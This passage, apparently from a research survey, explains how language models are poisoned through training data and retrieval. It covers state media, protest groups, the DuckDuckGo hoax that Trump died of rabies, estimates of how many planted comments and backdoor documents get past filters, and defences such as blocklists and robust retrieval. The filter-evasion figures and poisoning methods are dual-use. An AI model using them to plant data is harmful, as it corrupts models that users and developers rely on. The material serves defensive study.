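When each question retrieved only articles from the country where the question's language is spoken, the answers moved towards that country's claims. The bias was greatest when those articles were in English, and it exceeded 100% for two of the four models. State media may take a harder line when they write for foreigners, or English text may influence models' answers more. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

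Giving the models articles from all the claimants made their answers less biased and more consistent across languages, but these answers agreed with Wikipedia least often. Compared with no retrieval, state media lowered agreement with Wikipedia in 8 of 16 tests and raised it in 2, while passages from Wikipedia raised it in 7 of 8. The Wikipedia passages had an advantage because Wikipedia was also the answer key. The state-media collection contained only state media, whereas a real search would usually return a mixture of sources.

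### Is it poisoning if nobody aimed at a model?

Most of this text doesn't meet the definition of data poisoning, which requires an attacker. An editor at Xinhua in 2013 wanted to influence readers and had no reason to think about language models. Waight and colleagues say they have no evidence that governments deliberately tried to influence models in the past. Li and colleagues write that English-language state media increasingly serve to influence AI systems, but their data measure how common the text is and don't show why anyone published it.

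If a government republished the same article today so that crawlers would collect it, that would be poisoning, even if the text and its effect on a model were identical. Intent makes more difference to finding and fixing the problem. An investigator can find a planted falsehood by searching for the same wrong detail on many sites with few readers. State media don't fit that pattern, because they have known owners, long histories and real audiences. They also often contain no single false claim to ask a model about, so Waight and colleagues measured how favourable the answers were instead of how many were wrong. That measure needs a baseline, and English-language text isn't a neutral one because it has its own slants.

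A developer who finds a planted page can delete it and lose nothing of value, but deleting all state media from a Uyghur corpus would remove more than a sixth of the text, including whatever ordinary news it contains. Blocking state-media web addresses would leave the copies on other sites. Quality filters may not help much, because news agencies write clean prose. Researchers have studied this problem with Russian text.

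Adding independent text is more promising, for example by paying publishers that now refuse crawlers. Naming the source would also help. In Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026), Brandon Stewart, who co-wrote the *Nature* paper, says that language models "separate the message from the messenger". A chatbot can tell the user which government owns an outlet when it retrieves an article, but it can't do this reliably for something it learned in training.

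Unlike ordinary planters of false documents, governments can also stop other people from publishing. Filtering official articles out of a corpus does not supply the criticism that censors prevented people from writing.

Now that the effect is publicly known, governments have more reason to write text specifically for models to train on. Hendrix (2026), in *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda*, quotes the *Nature* paper's warning that political actors could borrow techniques from data poisoning. A government that did so could rewrite its text whenever developers found a way to exclude it.

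## Poisoning as protest, 2023 to 2026

Some people feed bad data to crawlers because they object to how AI companies collect training data, or to the technology itself. They include artists, website owners and a few people who say they work for AI companies. They want to make models less reliable or scraping more expensive, and unlike the KGB or a state broadcaster, they usually don't need anyone to believe a particular claim.

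### The protesters' case

The main complaint is about consent. Companies copy pictures and writing from the web without asking the people who made them, then sell products trained on that work. A site owner can publish rules against crawling, but compliance is voluntary, and some crawlers ignore them.

Crawlers also use the site's resources. Cloudflare, which delivers and protects web pages for many site owners, reported in *Trapping misbehaving bots in an AI Labyrinth* (2025) that AI crawlers sent its network more than 50 billion requests a day, just under 1% of all the web requests it saw. That count included crawlers that obeyed the rules. Cloudflare also found that blocking a crawler can alert its operator, who then changes tactics.

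Poisoning costs very little, while the other remedies are slow or expensive. Artists and authors are still fighting over the use of their work in training, and a single illustrator can seldom afford a lawsuit or negotiate a licence. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* summarises the argument that unreliable models would discourage companies from scraping creative work or building ever larger systems.

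The claim that creators have no other leverage is now weaker for large publishers. In July 2026 Cloudflare announced that a market for paid content had emerged, although the company has a commercial interest in saying so. Such a market does less for someone with a few hundred drawings that no AI company would license.

### What they feed to crawlers

The protesters' methods differ in what a crawler collects and in whether people are likely to see it too.

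| Practice | What the crawler collects | Who else sees it | Whom it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nightshade | Pictures with slight alterations | Everyone, but the changes are hard to notice | Image models |
| Trap sites | Endless generated text, often meaningless | Few people | Hardly anyone, since the text makes no claim worth believing |
| Poison Fountain | Pages of incorrect or harmful information | Anyone who follows the links | Models trained on the pages, and their users |
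| r/poisonai, a Reddit group | Invented news and anecdotes | Reddit's readers | Chatbots that search the web, their users, and readers who miss the joke |

In 2023, researchers at the University of Chicago introduced Nightshade, a tool that alters pictures to disrupt the image generators trained on them. It can change a picture of a dog slightly so that a model processes it as something like a cat, while a person still sees a dog. A model trained on enough of these pictures starts to draw cats when a user asks for dogs. In the researchers' laboratory tests, fewer than 100 altered pictures could disrupt the output of the image generator Stable Diffusion XL for a chosen prompt. They proposed the tool as a last defence against scrapers that ignore requests not to collect pictures.

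Nightshade alters pictures in ways that can mislead a model without misleading a person. Writers can't easily do the same with text, because a sentence that gives gold the wrong atomic number can mislead a reader as well as a model. People who poison text can only try to keep readers away from the page.

Trap sites do this with links that a human visitor has no reason to follow. Each link leads to a generated page whose own links lead to more generated pages, so a crawler that ignores the rules can keep downloading indefinitely. Nepenthes, a free trap program released in January 2025 and named after a genus of carnivorous plants, can fill its pages with text from a Markov chain, a simple method that picks each word according to which words tended to follow the previous ones in some sample text. The result is junk made of English words with no overall meaning, but the trap wastes the crawler's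 time whether or not a developer later discards the text.

### Poison Fountain

Poison Fountain started in early January 2026. Red Hot Cyber's *Poisoning AI Data* (2026) explains that the project asks website owners to link to prepared pages of incorrect or harmful information. Crawlers that follow the links collect the pages, and the organisers hope that companies will train language models on them. The project supplies a practically endless stream of this material, so site owners don't have to write any.

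Futurism repeats a claim by The Register, a technology news site, that the project's members work for major US AI companies. The Register got the claim from its own source, and the members' employers would not prove that the method works.

Supporters of Poison Fountain cite Anthropic's evidence that a small amount of bad data can poison a very large model. This is presumably the 250-document experiment by Souly and colleagues, which planted a backdoor. Poison Fountain is instead meant to make models worse in general, so its pages would have to compete with accurate text. A million pages of 1,000 tokens each would make up about 0.017% of a corpus the size of *Olmo 3*'s, even if every page got through the filters.

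Site owners may also make the poison easier to remove. One owner who considered taking part pointed out that saving a single response and serving it to every crawler would repeat the same text. Deduplication would delete nearly all of the copies.

The reports on Poison Fountain describe its purpose and method, but none measures its effect on a trained text model. They don't show that any company trained on its pages, or that any model's answers became worse. The same evidence is missing for trap sites and the Reddit group. Nightshade's results are for image models, so they don't show whether these efforts affected text models.

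The Reddit group's effect on training would be easier to test than the Pravda network's, because the group's members invent their stories instead of copying them. Researchers could turn off web search and ask a model trained on crawls from the second half of 2026 about those stories.

### The story that Trump died of rabies

The Reddit group is the only one of the four with a documented effect on a chatbot's answers about current events. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) calls it r/poison, but other reports and the Reddit statement quoted in the article call it r/poisonai. The group began in January 2026 and had about 46,000 followers by August.

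AdNews says that the group's posts work by resembling first-person accounts from real people, the kind of writing that AI companies most want. Many of the posts would fool almost no one. The Tom's Guide article *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* mentions a headline saying that US regulators had ruled that vanilla soy lattes are legally three-bean soups. The members' replies are more deceptive than the posts, because they treat each joke as true. Some insist that Vice President JD Vance died of rabies and complain that AI models wrongly label the story as satire.

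One post extended the Vance story to Donald Trump. It said that Trump had died of rabies on 7 June 2026 after Vance infected him, and that Vance had died two days earlier, "aged 205". In the post, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. had told Trump that the bite would make him immortal, citing an article Kennedy had written in red crayon on a restaurant colouring sheet when he was 14.

WKNA49, a site that looked like a local television station's, then ran the story as news. Jezebel's *Pranksters Successfully Trick DuckDuckGo's AI Into Telling People Trump Died of Rabies* (2026) describes it as a fake news site that itself seems to run largely on AI. The passage quoted by Tom's Guide leaves out the crayon and the colouring sheet, and has Kennedy relying on "literature Kennedy produced during his youth". The dermatologists' paper in *Cureus* had similarly repeated bixonimania without its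 jokes. Tom's Guide's article about the mistake calls WKNA49 "an official news channel", so the rewriting may have fooled people as well as software.

The search engine DuckDuckGo then repeated the story in Search Assist, a feature that puts a generated answer above the search results. The answer gave 7 June as the date of Trump's death and described the supposed circumstances. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026), it cited the WKNA49 article and an ABC News report about an Ohio man who had died of rabies. The ABC report did not mention Trump. A user who saw the citations but didn't open them would have thought that a national broadcaster had confirmed the death.

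Trump is among the most heavily covered people in the world, so the story seems to contradict the idea that planted pages do best in data voids. The wording of the search may explain why the hoax still appeared. A screenshot of the answer shows that someone had typed "when did trump die of rabies". That question assumes he died, and few accurate pages could match it, because reporters had no reason to write that Trump had not died of rabies. AdNews, however, reports that the false summary appeared when users asked whether the president was dead. That would be a much worse failure, because thousands of news reports about a living president should have competed with the hoax. None of the reports on the hoax says how many searches produced the answer.

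How long the answer was online is also uncertain, because no report says when it first appeared or when it was fixed. AdNews says only that the summary appeared "for some time". Its article came out on 19 August, but reporters had noticed the error on 25 June. Since the story was dated 7 June, the answer had presumably been online for no more than about 18 days when reporters found it. DuckDuckGo said that Search Assist had been "deliberately tricked" and that the company had fixed the result. Tom's Guide found that the answer no longer appeared.

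The incident doesn't show that the group changed what any model had learned. DuckDuckGo says Search Assist writes its answers from web pages it finds, so a single page can be enough to change an answer. The story was less than three weeks old, too recent to have come from training. Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University in Australia, told AdNews that such attacks are "pretty effective" at shaping what an AI understands, but he gave no measurements.

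### Cloudflare's decoys

In March 2025, more than a year before the rabies story, Cloudflare introduced AI Labyrinth, a trap that didn't depend on falsehoods. The feature is optional and available even to customers on free plans. When Cloudflare detects a crawler that seems to be ignoring a site's rules, it adds hidden links to the pages that the crawler receives. The links lead to pages that a language model wrote in advance, on subjects unrelated to the site.

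The pages waste the crawler's time and also help Cloudflare identify it. Cloudflare reasons that no real person would go four links deep into such a maze, so it records any visitor that does as a probable bot. It hides the links from ordinary visitors and tells search engines not to index the pages, which should also keep the pages out of search-connected chatbots.

Cloudflare says it does not want to add to misinformation on the internet, so its decoy content "is real and related to scientific facts", though irrelevant to the site. Hackaday's *Cloudflare's AI Labyrinth Wants Bad Bots To Get Endlessly Lost* (2025) explains that this matters because the decoys could plausibly end up in training data.

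Cloudflare doesn't explain in the announcement how it checks that the pages are accurate. It describes removing malicious code from them, but language models can make errors in fluent prose, and the company published no error rate. It also calls the maze "AI-generated nonsense" in the announcement, which is hard to reconcile with the policy. Cloudflare's documentation for the feature, *AI Labyrinth*, was still current in late August 2026.

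AI Labyrinth weakens the argument that protesters have to publish falsehoods, because a site owner can make scraping more expensive with true or meaningless pages. Protesters need false pages only if they want the model itself to give wrong answers.

### Objections and replies

TechRadar argues that chatbots already struggle with misinformation and that adding more will worsen the problem critics complain about. The wrong answers mostly reach users, who did not scrape anything. Members of r/poisonai can reply that their posts are obvious jokes and that a company that presents them as facts is at fault. Reddit, which partly agrees, told AdNews that it had taken no action against the group because its content "is clearly satire".

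This is a good defence of the original posts, but it doesn't cover what happens when the stories leave the group. The WKNA49 article removed some of the clues, and a person reading DuckDuckGo's answer had not chosen to visit a satire page. Anyone could check whether Trump was alive, but if the group had invented a drug interaction, it could have reached readers the same way and injured someone.

TechRadar points out that companies clean their data before training, so poisoning a commercial model takes far more than one misleading paragraph. Trap operators can answer that they succeed as soon as they waste a crawler's time, and that filtering costs money too. That answer works less well for Poison Fountain, whose organisers want the text to survive filtering. They would have to make it more plausible, which would also make it more likely to deceive a person who finds it. Nightshade largely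 avoids this problem because its changes mean nothing to a human viewer.

The damage may also fall on developers the protesters are not targeting. A large company can pay for better filters or license clean data, while a university or a small open project often depends on public crawls. TechRadar has raised concerns about specialised systems in hospitals, banks and government agencies, which often learn from narrower datasets with fewer checks. The concern is reasonable because a false page makes up a larger share of a small dataset, but TechRadar cites no case of a protest damaging such a system.

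Protesters can reply that small projects also use people's work without permission. Those who own sites can also spare projects that respect their rules by putting a trap behind a rule against crawling. A crawler that obeys the rule, as Common Crawl's does, never enters the trap. A public Reddit post offers no similar protection, because crawlers can collect it whether or not they obey such rules.

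DuckDuckGo was an odd target for a protest against companies that train models. Dellinger (2026) notes in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died* that its AI tools use models from Anthropic, Mistral and OpenAI. That same month, DuckDuckGo had released a browser extension for people who wanted to search without AI. The group embarrassed DuckDuckGo, while the companies that had trained the models received much less of the blame.

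## What data filters catch and miss, 2026

The organisers of Poison Fountain, like most people who plant text for crawlers, can't see whether their pages get past a developer's filters. In July 2026, Graf and colleagues published an estimate of how likely comments planted on other people's web pages are to end up in training data. Their method, HALFLIFE, multiplies a comment's chances of surviving each stage between the web page and the finished training corpus.

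### From a comment to a training corpus

The calculation has three terms:

chance of reaching the corpus = chance that a page accepts comments × chance that text extraction keeps the comment × chance that the page passes the filters

For the first term, the researchers searched 181,857 pages from a late-2025 Common Crawl release for signs of comment software and found them on 3.4% of the pages. In saved copies of pages with comments, they then replaced the comments with planted ones, short questions and answers that averaged 37.5 words. The extraction tool used for *Olmo 3* kept 71.9% of the planted comments. Finally, they ran the pages through the Olmo 3 project's filters. Simple rules kept 28.8% of the pages, language checks kept 40.4% of those, and the quality filter kept 47.1% of the pages that were left, so 5.5% passed all three.

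0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

Someone who tried to comment on random pages from the crawl would therefore get a comment into the corpus about once in 750 attempts. Most attempts would fail because the page doesn't take comments. A posted comment has about a 4% chance of reaching the corpus.

The planted comment hardly affects whether a page passes the filters. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, and the researchers judged that the planted text made no significant difference. Removing duplicate documents didn't help either, presumably because pages with different articles aren't duplicates even when they share a comment. The filters score whole pages, so a well-written article can help a false comment below it pass.

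Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of the documents in Common Crawl is more than Wikipedia's 0.067% share of the *Olmo 3* corpus. This comparison overstates the threat. An attacker would have to try every page in the crawl to reach 0.13%. Also, a 37-word comment under a 1,000-word article is less than 4% of the page, while a Wikipedia article is entirely Wikipedia text.

Souly and colleagues planted a simple backdoor with 250 documents. Getting that many poisoned pages into a corpus would take roughly 190,000 attempts, which the researchers consider feasible with automated commenting. A false claim about a well-documented subject would probably need many more pages.

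The researchers looked for comment software in saved pages, because testing live sites might have harmed the sites or their users. Saved pages don't always show whether a site has spam protection or a moderator, so 3.4% may be too high. In a separate count, only about 23% of pages with comments let people post without an account. The 3.4% estimate also depends on one project's filters, and a company with its own crawler and rules could get a very different result.

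### Why advertisements fail

Advertisers also put text on other people's pages, usually through automated exchanges that choose an advertisement as the page loads. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 crawled pages and found no text advertisements. About 93% of the slots were empty, because they are filled by JavaScript, which Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run.

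Crawlers that do run JavaScript would collect little more. When the researchers loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser, about three-quarters of the slots showed the advertisement in a separate frame, and its text did not become part of the page. The few slots with readable text contained Google's automatic topic links or stray code. The study left out sponsored articles, which publishers print as ordinary text, so its result applies only to automated advertising.

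### Why rewriting keeps false claims

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. To see how this affects planted text, the researchers added four kinds of poison to pages that had passed the filters. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

| Planted text | What the researchers looked for afterwards | Documents that still had it |
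|---|---|---|
| A trigger followed by random characters | The trigger and the random characters | 1.2% |
| A trigger followed by a repeat of the earlier text | The repeated text | 1.0% |
| A trigger followed by a harmful answer | The trigger | 6.7% |
| A claim that one brand is better than another | The claim | 65.3% |

Paraphrasing changes a text's wording but keeps its meaning. It can therefore remove random characters, which have no meaning, and break triggers, which work only if their exact wording survives. A false claim in ordinary prose can survive paraphrasing, and GPT-4o-mini had not been asked to check whether the claims were true. Rewriting is thus a good defence against many backdoors but a poor one against belief manipulation. It may even help the false claims that survive, since Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz found that rewriting a page in Wikipedia's style tends to raise its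 quality score.

### What the planted text did to models

The researchers also trained five models, with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on about 40 tokens of web text per parameter. Each training run included short texts that favoured one company in a pair: Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. The researchers wrote 60 texts for each pair, used 40 in training and kept 20 for the test.

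Each test item pairs a text favouring the attacker's choice with the same text with the names swapped. A model's score is the share of items in which it gave the first text a higher probability. A model with no preference would score about 50%. The table gives the results for four of the five sizes, with the poison rate measured in tokens.

| Parameters | Base model, no poison | Base model, 0.001% poison | Base model, 0.1% poison | After instruction tuning, no poison | After instruction tuning, 0.1% poison |
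|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 55.3% | 58.3% | 73.9% | 56.5% | 63.9% |
| 260 million | 53.3% | 59.8% | 73.0% | 54.8% | 59.7% |
| 709 million | 52.1% | 63.2% | 72.9% | 53.5% | 54.4% |
| 1.3 billion | 52.5% | 63.7% | 71.5% | 51.3% | 54.0% |

Every base model clearly shifted towards the attacker's choice. Instruction tuning on unpoisoned data removed most of the shift in the larger models. At the highest poison rate, the smallest model kept about 40% of the shift, and the two largest kept less than 15%.

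The poison in these runs had user and assistant labels, which a filter could easily find. Texts without labels were harder to filter and shifted the base models almost as much, by 17 to 20 points. Tuning removed this shift more easily than the shift from labeled texts, and in the largest model none of it remained.

Zhang and colleagues had found that preferences planted in 0.1% of the pretraining text did survive assistant training in models of up to 7 billion parameters. The two studies used different tuning data and different amounts of pretraining text, so it is unclear which result would hold for a commercial model.

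The base models' results also bear on whether an attacker needs to poison a fixed share of the corpus or a fixed amount of text. The table compares two models trained on similar amounts of poisoned text, although the larger model was trained on about eleven times as much text in total.

| Poisoned tokens | Shift in the 65-million-parameter model | Shift in the 709-million-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
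| About 260,000 to 280,000 | 9.5 points | 11.1 points |
| About 2.6 to 2.8 million | 18.6 points | 17.6 points |

The amount of poison predicts the shift in these preferences much better than its share of the training data does. The unpoisoned models had almost no preference between the brands, so their training text evidently contained little that would outweigh the poison. This fits the argument that a fixed number of documents can be enough in a data void, but it doesn't show whether the same holds for well-documented facts.

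Each run also had only 40 different poisoned texts, which the models must have seen many times, and the test used similar sentences. As with the repetitive documents that Slocum and colleagues tried, the effect may not extend to other uses of the claim.

### Filtering by source

When a page's form reveals little, a developer can consider who published it. The Latvian company Tilde did this for a model with 30 billion parameters that covers 34 European languages. It used blocklists of web domains linked to propaganda, many of which are illegal to distribute in the EU (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026, *TildeOpen LLM*).

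The remaining Russian text included strongly anti-Western and anti-Ukrainian material, so the team also filtered it by subject. A program sorted the documents into 200 groups by the words they tended to share. The team deleted every group whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects, which removed about 5% of the Russian documents. If those documents were of average length, they contained about 4 billion tokens, more than all the Macedonian text the team had collected.

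The deleted groups probably contained accurate histories and independent reporting on the war as well as propaganda. Removing them may create a data void, because a model trained on few Russian pages about the war has little to counteract any false page that gets through. In its account of the filter, the team doesn't report how much accurate text the filter removed or whether it changed the model's answers. The subject filter also covered only Russian, while the Pravda network publishes in dozens of languages.

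Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *SWARM*, measured how much propaganda a blocklist can catch. In January 2024 they searched for 20 recurring pro-Kremlin narratives, such as the claim that sanctions against Russia mainly hurt Europe, in nine languages on four search engines. Annotators read 2,183 of the returned documents in English translation and judged that 388 (18%) supported the narrative.

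The researchers merged four public lists of propaganda sites into one blocklist, which caught only 137 of the 388. Of the 251 it missed, 69% were on the sites of mainstream news outlets, governments, international organisations or fact-checkers. One was a commentary in the German daily *taz* arguing that sanctions had failed to hurt Russia and were backfiring on Europe.

The blocklist also flagged many documents that did not support a narrative. Researchers often summarise both kinds of error in an F1 score. It combines precision, the share of flagged documents that really belong to the target group, with recall, the share of the target group that the method finds:

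F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The score runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if precision and recall are both high. With a precision of 0.43 and a recall of 0.35, the blocklist scored 0.39.

### Filtering by content

Language models that read the documents did better. The best, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, reached an F1 score of 0.73 on the original text and 0.71 on English translations, where its precision was 0.73 and its recall 0.69. At that precision and recall, it would find about 268 of the 388 supporting documents, miss about 120 and wrongly flag about 100 others.

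Smaller models tended to flag any document that discussed the subject of a narrative, even if it was neutral. Tilde's subject filter has this weakness by design. People also found it hard to tell neutral discussion from endorsement. Agreement between annotators was 0.54, on a scale where 0 means agreement by chance and 1 means perfect agreement, and most of their disagreements were over documents that raised a narrative without endorsing it.

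A developer who used such a model on a whole crawl would probably get a much higher share of false alarms. The searches had looked for propaganda, which is why 18% of the documents supported it. If only 1% of the crawl did, and the model made errors at the same rates, almost nine in ten of the documents it flagged would be false alarms. The figure might be lower, because pages on unrelated subjects should be easier to rule out. Running a large model on every page of a crawl would also be expensive.

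Even a perfect detector of this kind would flag some true documents, because Tonneau and colleagues asked whether a document supported a narrative, which a writer can do with true statements or opinions. Deleting the *taz* commentary, for example, would remove a political view from the corpus. Checking facts requires a reference to compare them with, as in the medical knowledge-graph screen, and each reference covers only its own field.

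### Where the text came from, and when it changed

Site blocklists and whole-page scores are poorly suited to catching a false comment under a genuine article. Graf and colleagues suggest recording which parts of a page the publisher wrote and which came from visitors. A developer could then delete the comments before filtering or judge them separately, so a bad comment would not pass the quality filter just because the article is good. Deleting the comments would also remove useful discussion, including readers' corrections to the article.

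Another proposal is to give less weight to pages that let anyone post without logging in. This is easier to apply because the developer doesn't have to work out who wrote each passage, but it would penalise small blogs whose owners never changed a setting.

Developers could also compare copies of a page from successive crawls and flag pages that have gained comments. Honest comments also appear between crawls, so a flag would only mark a page for closer inspection. Developers would have to make the comparison before removing near-copies, since rules such as the one in *Olmo 3* keep only the latest version.

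The researchers haven't tested these ideas. None of them would catch a false article that someone publishes on their own site, because the site's owner wrote the text and it may have been there since the first crawl. The hashes and delayed snapshots that Carlini and colleagues proposed have the same limit.

Site owners can also reduce the problem by requiring accounts, limiting how quickly people can post, and moderating comments. About 85% of the pages with comments used WordPress, a program for running websites, so changing that one program could protect a large share of them.

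### Requiring retrieved documents to agree

A chatbot that searches the web can compare several pages before it answers. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that keeps one false page from affecting how the model reads the others. In the simplest version, the model answers the question separately from each retrieved passage. A program counts the keywords in these answers and keeps those that appear often enough, and the model writes its final answer from them. If nine passages give Everest as the highest mountain and one gives Fuji, the program drops "Fuji" because it appears only once.

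The researchers tested the method on questions about recent news, with one false passage among ten. The defence reduced how often the model Mistral gave the planted answer from 80% to 15%. For 38% of the questions, they could prove that the answer would remain correct whatever an attacker wrote in the one false passage. This guarantee no longer holds when five of the ten passages are false. Xiang and colleagues note that no method based only on the passages can work unless the useful honest ones outnumber the false ones.

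Later methods compare documents in other ways but still depend on an honest majority or something stricter:

- Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, also have the model answer from each document separately. A program looks for contradictions between the answers, and the system keeps the largest group of documents that don't contradict one another. If two groups are equally large, it prefers the one with higher-ranked pages. The main proof assumes that at most a fifth of the documents are malicious.
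- Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *RAGSentinel*, measure how each document changes the internal state of a separate language model, and discard documents whose effect is far from that of the majority. Their proof requires fewer than half of the documents to be poisoned.
- *PRA-RAG* (2026) combines information from several small samples of the retrieved texts. In its standard test, 20% of the texts are poisoned, rounded down, which means one text in eight.

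These assumptions are reasonable for a popular subject on a good search engine. They fail in a data void, where the planted pages may be the only results. For several months, a search for bixonimania would have returned pages that agreed with one another, all from the same hoax.

### How copies pass for agreement

The sources in an honest majority also have to be independent, and many news articles are copies. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) compared 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 and found that 18.9% had a near-copy at another outlet. Most of the 150 matching pairs it examined were news-agency stories, articles shared between papers with the same owner, or licensed content. The rest included press releases and 27 false matches. If six of ten retrieved passages are copies of one mistaken agency report, a method that counts passages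 will count the mistake six times.

To test whether language models account for this, the researchers invented 80 false claims about people who don't exist and asked four models whether each was true. The models saw either one report of the claim or three, each under the name of a different invented outlet. In one version, a note explained that all three came from a single agency story.

| Model | One report | Three identical copies | Three differently worded reports | Three identical copies with the note |
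|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 6% | 71% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 100% | 0% |

The percentages are the shares of false claims each model accepted. Copies strongly influenced the two smaller models, Llama 3.2 and phi4, and the note made no significant difference to either. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the note but overcorrected. When the note was present, it also rejected every true claim about an invented person, although it had accepted most claims from a single report without a note. It seems to have treated the note as a warning instead of counting the three copies as one source.

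All four models accepted these claims about invented people at nearly the same rates whether they were true or false, because the models had no prior information about the people. False claims were harder to plant when they contradicted a fact the model had probably already learned. With three copies, phi4 accepted 24% of such claims, compared with 90% of false claims about invented people.

Several paraphrases of one document can persuade a language model more often than several separate documents. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, gave models documents that opposed their initial answers to controversial yes-or-no questions. Llama-3.1-70B changed its answer in 69.8% of cases when the documents were paraphrases of one original and in 62.9% when they were separate documents, though on average it needed slightly more paraphrases than separate documents before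 it changed. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which exact repetition of one source swayed models as much as several sources did.

### Removing the copies first

A system can try to group copies and show the model only one report from each group. Metales and colleagues tested a standard program that compares runs of five words. It linked 92% of lightly edited reprints to the original, but none of the 200 articles that a language model had reworded.

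Waiting for two apparently separate sources is therefore a poor rule. If an attacker publishes ten edited copies of a lie, the chance that the program misses at least one is:

1 − 0.92¹⁰ ≈ 0.57

A rule that accepts a claim only if more than one independent source reports it can accept a lie when a copy goes undetected, because the copy counts as another source. In a simulation, the rule accepted 57% of copied lies and all of the reworded ones. It also rejected half of the true claims, because only one source had reported them.

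The researchers then compared the details in each pair of reports, such as names, dates and numbers. An independent reporter usually finds something new, whereas a rewrite tends to repeat the details of the original. They treated a report as a copy if fewer than 40% of its details were new:

novelty = details missing from the earlier report ÷ all details in the later report

This test caught 91% of the articles that phi4 had reworded and wrongly flagged 1 of 100 independent reports. When phi4 also invented details, the test caught 74%. It recognised only 17% of ordinary news stories based on the same source, because journalists who rewrite a press release usually add their own details.

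The team ran both programs on about 15,000 real news articles with false claims inserted. Given every report, phi4 accepted 57% to 67% of the false claims. With only one report from each group, it accepted 9% of the false claims that were copied, 14% of those that were reworded and 34% of those with invented details. It also accepted slightly fewer true claims.

This is a large improvement, but it depends on finding a connection between the texts. Two outlets can agree to publish the same lie and write their articles separately, and Metales and colleagues have no solution for that. Quan and colleagues similarly warn that an attacker can write several false documents that support one another. Zhemao's articles on the Chinese Wikipedia about the silver mine at Kashin supported one another in this way.

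### What developers disclose

Some developers of open models describe their filters in detail. The *Olmo 3* report gives the number of documents left after each step, and its filters are public, so anyone can run a test like HALFLIFE on them. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* and *Gaperon* say that their quality ratings include accuracy. Bergmanis and colleagues say that they tried to remove propaganda, and they name the subjects they deleted.

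Such descriptions show what a developer tried to remove, but not how much of it remained in the corpus. A developer could test this by adding known false pages to a copy of the raw crawl and reporting how many passed every filter. HALFLIFE did this for comments, and the same test would work for a full article like the one that gives gold the wrong atomic number.

Graf and colleagues warn that attackers can study published filters and data sources, so open projects may be easier targets. They expect languages with little text on the web to be especially exposed. But keeping filters secret would also stop outside researchers from finding gaps in them.

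### Repair after training

If planted text gets past the filters, later training may weaken its effect even if no one has noticed the problem. Instruction tuning weakened the brand preferences in the larger models this way. A developer who knows which claim is false can also train the model on the right answer. The developer should then test related questions, because such training damaged some of Tian and Rizoiu's models.

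Machine unlearning works only on documents the developer has identified, and a planted comment is hard to find because the page around it is genuine. Developers could search visitors' comments first if they labelled them when building the corpus, as Graf and colleagues propose for filtering.

Removing the false text and retraining from scratch is the surest repair, but also the most expensive. Tilde's model took about 1.5 million GPU-hours to train, and retraining it would take about as many. A developer who can't afford that can supply accurate text in the prompt, as Tian and Rizoiu did in their bushfire experiment, but this helps only with questions for which someone has prepared a correction.
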